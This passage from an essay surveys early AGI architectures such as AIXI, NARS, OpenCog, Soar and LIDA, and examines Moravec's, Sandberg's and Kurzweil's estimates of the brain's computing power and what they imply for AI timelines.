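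Each cycle takes on the order of 2^*l* × *t* time. If *l* is 100 bits, roughly the space a 12-letter word takes up in a computer's memory, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of that length. If *t* is a thousandth of a second, a single action would take about 10^27 seconds, or three billion times the age of the universe. The search for proofs takes additional time, but is done only once. If proofs may be 200 bits long, the search takes more than 10^64 steps, and Hutter notes that proofs will typically have to be much longer than the programs they are about.

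Faster computers hardly help. A machine a thousand times faster, which would take twenty years of Moore's law, could handle programs only ten bits longer in the same time. Ten bits is little more than one letter, and useful programs are thousands or millions of bits long.

Hutter claimed to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". This is an extreme form of the hardware-limited view in theory, since unlimited computing power would solve the whole problem, but it supports the algorithm-limited view in practice, because no computer anyone could build would be enough without much better methods. Hutter accepted this. He thought it would almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor of 2^*l* while keeping the agent fully general, and he expected practical systems to need special-purpose algorithms from the start.

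Veness and colleagues, who included Hutter, built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent uses only predictors that depend on a limited number of the most recent bits of its history, at most 96 in their experiments, rather than all programs. It also samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures instead of examining every one, and explores the promising ones further.

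They gave the agent no rules and let it learn eight small problems by trial and error. These included mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and poker with a three-card deck. With enough practice and search, it performed almost optimally in all of them. Tic-tac-toe took half a million cycles of experience and about four seconds of search per move on a workstation with eight processor cores.

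They also tried a version of Pacman in which the agent could see only the walls beside it and whatever lay in a straight line from it, though it could smell nearby food. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

These results are good evidence that a single learning method can master several unrelated games, which Deep Blue could not do, but weak evidence that the method would scale up. The agent played better with more practice and more search, so faster hardware would have helped to some extent. But Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 bits, far more than the agent could look back over.

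### A measure of universal intelligence

AIXI also gave Hutter and his student Legg a way to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would suit a monkey or a new learning algorithm as well as a person, since tests designed for humans clearly do not. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defines the intelligence of an agent π as

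$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, *V* is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent's score is therefore its average success over all these environments, weighted toward the simple ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

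Deep Blue scores very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it learns some simple pattern in many environments. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this average.

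Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers when *k* is 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People reject 58 because the rule behind it is so complicated. Legg and Hutter argued that since intelligence tests reward people for preferring simple rules, a measure of intelligence should too.

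*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the environments people care about may not be the ones with short descriptions. But infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, and any weights with a finite total must become tiny for nearly all the complicated ones. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable, though the exact rule of halving the weight for each extra bit is a choice.

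Legg and Hutter acknowledged two other weaknesses in the measure. Nobody can compute *K*, so Υ is a definition of intelligence and not a usable test. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, so changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly capable agents. They were also unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from the human senses. A person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, which makes Υ a poor guide to when a machine will reach the human level.

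Υ also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that needed a billion years to choose each action would score the same as one that made the same choices in a second.

### NARS

Wang thought this omission left out the essence of intelligence. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) starts from the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or resources. In *NARS*, Wang splits this assumption into three demands: the system must run on finite processing capacity, work in real time, and accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. It is "non-axiomatic" because all its beliefs are open to revision.

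Ordinary software does not meet these demands. A programmer who writes an algorithm for sorting names assumes that the computer will have all the names and enough time to finish. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, Wang calls this the computational mode of problem solving. In the intelligent mode, the system has too little knowledge and time, and does as well as it can with them.

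NARS stores its beliefs as short statements such as "robins are a kind of bird" and attaches two numbers to each. *NARS as an AGI* defines both in terms of *w*⁺, the amount of evidence for the statement, and *w*, the total amount for and against it. The frequency is *f* = *w*⁺/*w*, the share of the evidence that is positive. The confidence is *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a positive constant. Confidence starts at zero and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, but never reaches it.

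Take the statement "birds fly", set *k* to 1, and count each bird that the system meets as one unit of evidence:

| Birds met | Birds that fly | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more bird, which cannot fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

A system that stored only the frequency could not distinguish these two cases, so it could not determine how much to revise its belief after observing a penguin. Wang (2011) therefore argues that a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief.

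The formula for confidence is based on how much the next *k* observations could change the frequency. With *k* = 1, the bird after the first four will move the frequency either up to 4/5 or down to 3/5. The confidence is 1 minus the width of this range, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A larger *k* gives a lower confidence for the same evidence. With *k* = 10, the same four birds would give a confidence of only 0.29.

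Wang stresses that high confidence means a belief is stable, not that it is true. A system that had observed 100 birds, all in a penguin colony, would be very confident that birds cannot fly.

NARS draws new conclusions from pairs of statements that share a term. From "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" it deduces that robins are animals. From "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety flies" it tentatively concludes that birds fly, but a single case supplies at most one unit of evidence, so with *k* = 1 the confidence cannot exceed 0.5. When two beliefs about the same statement rest on separate evidence, the system adds the amounts of evidence together. Reasoning and learning are therefore the same process, which makes the design unified in Wang's sense.

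NARS cannot follow up every possible conclusion, so it divides its time among tasks and beliefs according to priority. Each inference step is small and takes a roughly fixed amount of time. When asked a question, NARS reports the best answer it has found so far and may give a better one later. The same question can get different answers at different times, depending on what the system has learned and what other tasks it is processing.

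Wang saw no point in waiting for faster computers, because they would ease this scarcity without ending it. If a problem offers 20 choices at every step, a machine a thousand times faster can look only a little more than two steps further ahead, since three more steps would take 8,000 times as much computation. Greater speed also wouldn't reveal whether a stranger will repay a loan. And because the system has to accept new tasks at any time, it can always receive more work than it can finish.

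Wang built NARS on ordinary computers and never believed that conventional hardware had caused earlier AI to fail. He granted that special hardware with many processors would make the system more efficient. He therefore designed it on the assumption that the right principles matter most.

In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang planned to extend the formal model in stages, each with a richer language and more rules. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a report on version 2.2 in 1993 and one on version 3.0 in 1995. His written specification of the logic, *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, is dated September 2010. By then he had working programs that took statements and questions from a user in a formal language and reasoned about them. These programs showed that the logic could run on a computer, but not that it could handle as much experience as a child has in a week.

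### Hawkins's memory model and Cyc

Wang also classes two very different projects as unified. Jeff Hawkins, known for the Palm Pilot handheld computer, based his single technique on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. His model is called Hierarchical Temporal Memory. In the project's description, which Wang reproduces, the neocortex is "not a computing system, it is a memory system". It has structure at birth but almost no knowledge, and it learns by storing sequences of sensory input and using them to predict what comes next.

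The model represents each input by activating a few of its many cells, so different inputs rarely have similar representations. Lower regions of the hierarchy learn brief, local patterns, and higher regions learn longer, more abstract ones. A failed prediction indicates that the input is unusual. The model learns continuously from its input, without a separate training period.

Hawkins argued from the speed of neurons that the brain retrieves answers from memory instead of calculating them. A person can recognise a cat in a photograph in about half a second. A neuron needs roughly five thousandths of a second to fire and recover, so a signal can pass through a chain of only about 100 neurons in that time. If Hawkins is right, comparisons of calculating speed are a poor guide to how close a computer is to a brain. But a hundred steps can still involve an enormous amount of work if millions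 of neurons are active at each step, so the argument does not show that a cheap computer would be enough. By 2010 his company, Numenta, had released software that could recognise simple line drawings but was far from a general intelligence.

Lenat's Cyc relies on explicit knowledge, which its staff write as facts and rules of thumb in a formal language called CycL. A program then draws logical conclusions from them. For example, if Cyc contains the rules that people are asleep at night and that sleeping people do not answer the telephone, it can infer that 3 a.m. is a bad time to call. The facts and rules cover subjects from weather and money to history and politics, because an ordinary conversation may touch on any of them.

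Cyc relied heavily on human labour and much less on computing power. By 1995, after about 100 person-years of work, Lenat's staff had entered roughly a million axioms by hand. This was the number they had originally expected to need, but Cyc still lacked general common sense, so either the estimate was too low or knowledge in this form was not enough. Lenat believed that knowledge was the bottleneck, and he kept adding more.

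### The case for many parts

Yudkowsky thought that the search for a single essence of intelligence was the main reason for AI's earlier failures. He called it "physics envy", because physicists do find simple laws beneath complicated events. Evolution, however, had no reason to make minds simple. He compared the parts of a mind to organs. A heart does not help an animal with any particular task, such as catching prey, but the animal dies without it. He argued that the parts of a mind likewise depend on each other, so a design that leaves some of them out may produce no mind at all, rather than a weaker one.

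He applied this to claims that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He wrote that they had, at most, the architecture of an earthworm's brain. An earthworm with far more neurons would still lack the specific structures that people think with, so he thought computing power alone would not be enough.

Yudkowsky thought physics envy had also wasted good ideas. Lenat's earlier program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky considered its results unprecedented, if perhaps mildly exaggerated. Yet hardly anyone reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc. Researchers had treated the program as a failed theory of intelligence rather than a useful component.

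Hutter and Yudkowsky disagreed less than these remarks suggest. Hutter held that intelligence is simple in theory because a one-line formula defines it, but he agreed that anyone who wants to reduce the computation required should combine many special-purpose methods. Yudkowsky's criticism is a stronger objection to Wang, who expected a single technique to work in practice. It still isn't decisive, because one set of rules may produce many different abilities, as Wang intended NARS to do.

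### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel's design is the best example from the AGI group of an architecture with many parts. He began it as the Novamente AI Engine, and in 2008 he and his colleagues started an open-source successor called OpenCog. Its processes all work on one shared store of knowledge, a network of nodes and links. A node may stand for a thing, a category or an action, and a link for a relation between them. Links can also join more than two nodes, or connect to other links, so the network can represent statements about statements.

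Three main processes read and change this network:

- **Probabilistic inference** draws uncertain conclusions from what the network already contains. If a virtual dog has found that fetching usually pleases its owner, and that pleasing its owner usually brings a treat, it can estimate the chance that fetching will bring a treat.
- **Evolutionary program learning** creates new procedures. It generates many small programs, tests them, and makes variations on the ones that score best, much as a breeder does with animals.
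- **Attention allocation** gives each item in the network a number for its current importance. Items that prove useful gain importance and pass some of it to their neighbours, while the rest fade. The other processes spend most of their time on the important items.

Goertzel's inference system, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), records how much evidence supports a belief, as NARS does, but it takes its rules from probability theory, which Wang avoided. *PLN and NARS* (2024) explains that the NARS rules are meant to let a system generalise from experience without assuming prior probabilities, which are estimates made before seeing any evidence. PLN can draw on a large body of established mathematics, but a system that is new to a subject may have no good basis for its priors.

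Sharing one network was supposed to save a great deal of computing. Each process alone runs into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If a procedure involves 20 yes-or-no choices, the evolutionary learner has to search about a million candidates. If inference can settle ten of those choices from past experience, only about a thousand remain. Goertzel called this mutual help "cognitive synergy", and his estimate of the hardware he needed depended on it.

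According to Wang, the project's hypothesis was that the complete design would reach and eventually exceed human-level intelligence on a "reasonably-sized distributed network" of computers. So Goertzel thought the project needed no exotic hardware or new scientific discovery, and that the main task was to finish and tune the system. But if synergy turned out to be weak, he would need vastly more computing power, and he could find that out only by building a fairly complete system. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, doubted that anyone could predict how such a collection of interacting parts would behave as a whole.

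By about 2010 there was little evidence for synergy. It consisted of Novamente's game of fetch, the simple virtual animals that the OpenCog developers were controlling, and their experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot. These demonstrations showed that the parts could work together, but a much simpler program could also have learned to fetch.

### Soar and LIDA

Soar came from mainstream AI and was much older than the AGI group. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started it in the early 1980s. In a 1973 paper, Newell had complained that psychologists were testing one small question after another without getting closer to a theory of the whole mind. Wang cites that paper as the argument for integrated designs.

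Soar stores its long-term knowledge as "if-then" rules and compares them with a description of the current situation. If the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to work that out. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it does not have to solve the same problem again. For example, a program that has worked out how to get round a blocked corridor can do so immediately the next time.

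Soar's builders long tried to use as few mechanisms as possible, with one kind of permanent memory and one kind of learning, but they later gave this up. The description that Wang reproduces mentions separate memories for procedures, facts and episodes, and four kinds of learning, including learning from rewards and remembering particular events. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since experienced researchers had tried hard to keep the design simple and found that a simple design was not enough.

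A perfectly rational system would use everything it knew on every task, but finding the relevant knowledge gets harder as the store grows and deadlines shorten. To limit the computation needed, Soar's builders aimed for an approximation that was fast enough to use. Soar had the best practical record of the integrated designs. In the late 1990s, Soar programs flew simulated military aircraft in a large American training exercise. People had written most of the programs' rules, so the exercise was better evidence that the architecture worked at scale than that it could learn a new job.

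Franklin's LIDA is closer to psychology. Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes its central idea, which comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. Many small, specialised processes do most mental work unconsciously and at the same time. Groups of them compete for access to a "global workspace" of very limited capacity. The winning group's content becomes available to the whole system, which can then handle a situation that no single process could.

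LIDA does this in a repeated cycle. It perceives its surroundings, and small programs called attention codelets look for what matters and form coalitions around it. The strongest coalition enters the workspace, and LIDA then chooses an action and learns from the workspace's contents. In Franklin's account, a human mind goes through several such cycles a second. Planning and other slow thinking take many cycles. With practice, an action such as driving becomes automatic and no longer needs the workspace.

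On this theory, a mind handles new problems through a narrow channel, so it has to be selective no matter how fast its hardware is. Waser feared that systems without a similarly strict limit had no precedent. That worry may be misplaced, because the limit could be an accident of human biology.

In 2010, LIDA was mainly a detailed theory, with only parts of it implemented in software. The US Navy had used its predecessor, IDA, to negotiate with sailors by email about their next postings. LIDA added several kinds of learning to IDA's design. Franklin, Wang, Goertzel and others had also used LIDA as a common vocabulary for comparing their systems.

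### Voss's learning system and seed AI

Voss's system is not in Wang's table, but it lies between the unified and the integrated designs. Voss thought general intelligence needs only a limited number of basic functions, such as forming concepts, recognising patterns and directing attention, if they are closely integrated. He wanted them to share one representation of knowledge, which the system would build from its own input. He planned to give the system the basic abilities of an animal first and add language and abstract thought later.

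Voss believed that the hardware of 2002 was already adequate if the design was right. Among these builders, he gave the plainest statement of the view that progress was limited by algorithms. His claim is also one of the hardest to check, because his company kept much of the detail private. Its first commercial product, an automated telephone agent for businesses, showed that customers would pay for some of what he had built, but a system can handle one kind of telephone call without being general.

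Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a program that would begin with modest abilities and then improve its own design. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution produced very complicated animals before it produced general intelligence. Human designers can plan ahead, so they could reverse the order by starting with a crude but complete mind, which could help build everything that came after it.

He divided such a mind into five levels. Code is the lowest, followed by sensory modalities, which handle senses such as vision. Concepts are patterns that the mind extracts from sensory experience, thoughts are combinations of concepts, and deliberation is a series of thoughts directed at a goal. He regarded the sensory level as essential and blamed early AI researchers for assuming that a mind could do without it. He expected even a primitive, "imbecilic" first version to need a tremendous amount of machinery.

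Others hoped for a much smaller seed. Waser reports that Daniel Oblinger thought most current AGI work might prove unnecessary, because a minimal system with the right drives and some social ability could teach itself the rest with human help. Waser liked the idea of a seed but doubted that it could be so small. Studies of twins raised apart find surprisingly similar choices and behaviour, which suggested to him that genes specify much of the human mind. If so, a seed's designers would have to supply an equivalent.

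A seed AI would make computing power a less reliable guide to when AGI would arrive. If a program could make its own algorithms more efficient, the hardware it started on might later support a far more capable mind. But the first version would still have to program well enough to improve itself, and nobody knew how much computing power that would take. Yudkowsky had no working program as evidence, and in 2010 seed AI was still a theory.

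## Was computing power what was missing?

Designers who hoped that a small program would improve itself still had to guess how much computing power it needed to start. Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose forecast Gubrud had cited, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He also claimed that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. Most of the dispute was about this claim, because a computer as fast as a brain would still need a suitable program.

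### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and roboticists had written vision programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten million-point images a second, and that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

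- **Retina:** 100 instructions × 1 million points × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- **Brain:** 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's ratio of brain volume to retina volume is rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A sheet one centimetre square and that thick would have one thirty-thousandth the volume of the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain he assumed, so his ratio of 100,000 implies a retina about a third that size.

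In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a web page drawn from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) divided the total among 100 billion neurons and got 1,000 instructions a second for each. He granted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was thinking of efficient programs that would do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

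One of Moravec's two checks on the total compared the brain's memory with its speed. He guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, which would give the brain 100 million megabytes of memory. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, about the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history.

Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. The match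 therefore does little to rule out a brain ten times as powerful as Moravec estimated.

By this estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain in computing power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to spend $20 million to replace one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000.

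Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that a personal computer provided just over 100 MIPS in 1997 and had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years until about 1980, then every 18 months, and by the late 1990s every year. Twenty doublings from 1997 would end in 2017 if each took a year, in 2027 if each took 18 months, and in 2037 if each took two years. Moravec's forecast that home computers would reach that speed before 2030 therefore allowed for some slowing, but not for a return to two-year doubling.

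He knew that many engineers expected the trend to end, but he pointed out that they had written similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were approaching three thousandths of a millimetre, and that progress had then sped up.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many long-time AI researchers scoffed at these dates. Half a century of work had barely produced the mental ability of an insect, so they thought human-level AI would more likely take a few more centuries. Moravec answered that AI had "marked time" for 30 of those years. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

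In Moravec's account, AI researchers got more computers but not faster ones from the mid-1960s to 1990, because budgets for each machine fell as fast as prices did. Laboratories used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer supplied 1 MIPS, and since nobody needed to buy anything cheaper, power began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

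Results improved at the same time. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, but a decade later they were driving across the country. At 10 MIPS, the good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and the best of them eventually learned everything that way. Moravec expected learning to become more important as computers got faster.

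Moravec had something close to a control group in chess. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity, so chess escaped the stall in computing power. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs went from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's rating of over 2,700. Moravec credited the improvement to a few good ideas and better-tuned scoring, but especially to a ten-million-fold increase in how many lines of play the machines could examine.

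The timing fits his claim well, but it doesn't isolate computing power as the cause. Sphinx II, Carnegie Mellon's 1992 speech recogniser, had over 100 MIPS available, along with a statistical learning method and hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers. A 1-MIPS machine could hardly have used all that speech, but a fast machine still needed the recordings to learn from.

### How his own estimate moved

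Moravec had been making such forecasts since 1974 and changed them several times. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts their history, starting in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, however, held that existing machines were fast enough for human-level AI.

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate, operations a second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
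|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given the kind of effort that weapons laboratories made | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold. He first counted switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and in the 1990s by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

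Moravec's expected date slipped by about 45 years. The hundredfold increase in the computing power thought necessary explains at most about 13 of those years, since hardware would make it up in fewer than seven doublings, even at the old pace of one every two years. Most of the delay came from a change in the assumed budget. In 1974 Moravec imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but by the late 1990s he was waiting for a machine that a household could buy. Going from a few billion dollars to $1,000 takes more than 20 doublings. The slipping dates therefore show that a forecast based on hardware depends heavily on who will pay for it, and critics who cite them as proof that he did not understand the brain are mostly wrong.

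By 2004 several supercomputers could perform more than 10 trillion operations a second, which Hans Moravec had estimated in the 1980s would be enough to match a brain. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Roboticists could not use these machines, so the existence of the machines did not show whether that much power was enough.

### Sandberg's estimate, and why it hardly moved the date

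The journal that published the 1998 article also printed readers' comments with Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) questioned whether faster computers drove progress in AI. Anders Sandberg, who later studied brain emulation at Oxford, questioned Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. It is flat and highly regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded from this that Moravec's total might be 10 to 100 times too small, but it would actually be 10 to 100 times too large, because 1,000 MIPS multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 is 1 to 10 million MIPS.

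Sandberg based his own estimate on the cortex rather than the retina. He divided the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 neurons, which gives roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are about 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second, the links carry 10^16 signals a second. A computer that used one instruction per signal would need 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

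Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor way to measure computation, because a brain may need an enormous number of them to produce a simple result, and he cared about the result. He admitted that his estimate, which was based on the retina, could be too high if evolution had packed the retina unusually tightly because vision matters so much. It could also be too low, since the retina has to be thin and transparent, and tissue elsewhere in the brain may have found better solutions. Another reader, Paul Hughes, wanted to multiply the estimate by a hundred to allow for microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron. This was easier for Moravec to answer, since an estimate of what the whole retina achieves already includes whatever happens inside its cells.

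Nobody could settle the biology, but a 100-fold difference between estimates of the brain's computing power changes the forecast surprisingly little. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, hardware that meets Sandberg's estimate becomes affordable less than seven years after hardware that meets Moravec's. If it doubles every two years, the delay is about 13 years. So anyone who trusted the trend could be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right decade for the hardware.

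Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, thought the trend might not be necessary. He guessed that an engineer could add less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a high-end desktop computer and match Deep Blue on tasks besides chess. In that case, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and only the programming remained. Moravec was interested but warned that ordinary processors usually catch up with special-purpose hardware, as he had seen happen repeatedly in robotics.

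### Kurzweil and the brain-emulation roadmap

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil reached the same figure as Sandberg, 10^16 calculations a second. He thought this would be enough to reproduce what the regions of the brain do, without simulating every neuron. He suggested that copying a particular person's mind would take about 10^19. He had earlier estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he conceded that people disputed the software much more than the hardware.

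Like Moravec, who plotted the price of computing for 150 machines, Kurzweil plotted it for 49 in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*. He expected Moore's law to end around 2019 but thought new kinds of computer, such as chips with thousands of layers, would continue the trend.

Kurzweil thought matching the human brain would take a hundred times more computing than Moravec did, yet he expected to get it sooner. In a timeline published by the German computing magazine Computerwoche, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second in 2020. Moravec expected $1,000 to buy a hundredth of that before 2030. Their disagreement over how fast prices would fall affected their dates more than their disagreement over how much computing the brain required.

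Accounts of Kurzweil's own price trend differ. In the Computerwoche timeline, $1,000 buys a thousand times a brain's power in 2030, which would be 10^19 calculations a second. The forecasting research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, takes a much lower figure from Kurzweil's book, 10^17 in the early 2030s. AI Impacts thinks the book based its 2045 date for the singularity largely on hardware trends and a guess at how much machine computing would transform society. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029.

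Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later took a more cautious route. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated what it would take to run a detailed simulation of a scanned human brain. An emulation could in principle think without anyone understanding how thinking works, so building one would not require discovering the right algorithm. But it needs far more computing power, because nobody knows which details of the brain are safe to leave out.

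AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the roadmap's requirements for three levels of detail. A model of the brain as a network of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOPS, one that also includes electrical behaviour within each cell needs 10^22, and one that includes the cell's chemistry needs 10^25. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered these levels the most plausible.

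The table compares the estimates, treating an instruction, a calculation and a floating-point operation as roughly equal. The resulting error is small compared with the differences between the estimates.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Multiple of Moravec's | Extra wait if power doubles yearly | Extra wait if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1 | None | None |
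| Sandberg, 1998, and Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 100 | 7 years | 13 years |
| Roadmap: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 10,000 | 13 years | 27 years |
| Roadmap: electrical behaviour | 10^22 | 100 million | 27 years | 53 years |
| Roadmap: cell chemistry | 10^25 | 100 billion | 37 years | 73 years |

At this range the brain estimate does matter, and the price trend matters about as much. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level of emulation. The years were 2019, 2033 and 2044 on the trend for supercomputers, and 2042, 2068 and 2087 on the trend for commodity computers. The dates imply that supercomputers double in power about every 13 months and commodity machines about every two years. For the simplest emulation, the choice of trend changes the date by 23 years.

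A recent essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the total lies between the roadmap's two lower levels. Laboratories can already assemble that many chips, so computing power is no longer the main thing missing, at least for this route. The experts cited in the essay still do not expect anyone to emulate a human brain before the mid-2040s, and then perhaps only for a few seconds. Preparing, slicing and scanning a single brain would take months.

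### Whose computer sets the pace?

Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, told Moravec that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more optimistic about how soon AI would come. But he could not tell whose computer Moravec's argument depended on. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the best machine any researcher had, Moravec needed to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990, and he had described only the typical one. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, large parallel computers, before 1990.

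During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried in half a dozen ways to run his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from them, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He said that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use. His account is a good explanation of why the Connection Machine helped AI researchers so little. It also shows that a computer's advertised speed can be a poor guide to what a researcher can do with it, which is a problem for anyone who plots progress against MIPS.

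On firing researchers, Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would multiply their computing power by 100 and put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the plan would still work by Moravec's own logic. If a hundredth of the researchers shared a tenth of the money, each would have ten times as much as before, which equals more than three years of progress if computing power doubles every year.

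### Speed or knowledge?

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained, and they blamed their slow progress on the huge amount still to be encoded. If they were right, faster computers would not help them much, and success in chess would not be evidence about progress in their fields.

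One of Moravec's examples falls outside Hanson's list. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years. Speed clearly mattered in abstract reasoning too. However, a theorem prover needs only a few axioms, while the researchers Hanson had in mind were trying to give machines common sense.

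In his reply to Hanson, Moravec said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off "the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed that this made knowledge a requirement too, and asked whether Moravec granted that gathering it might not keep pace with hardware.

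Moravec never quite answered this directly. He accepted that perfecting larger systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would do that work. A better reply would have been that programs that learn from examples can use some of their extra speed to gain knowledge, as the text readers did, though somebody still has to provide the examples.

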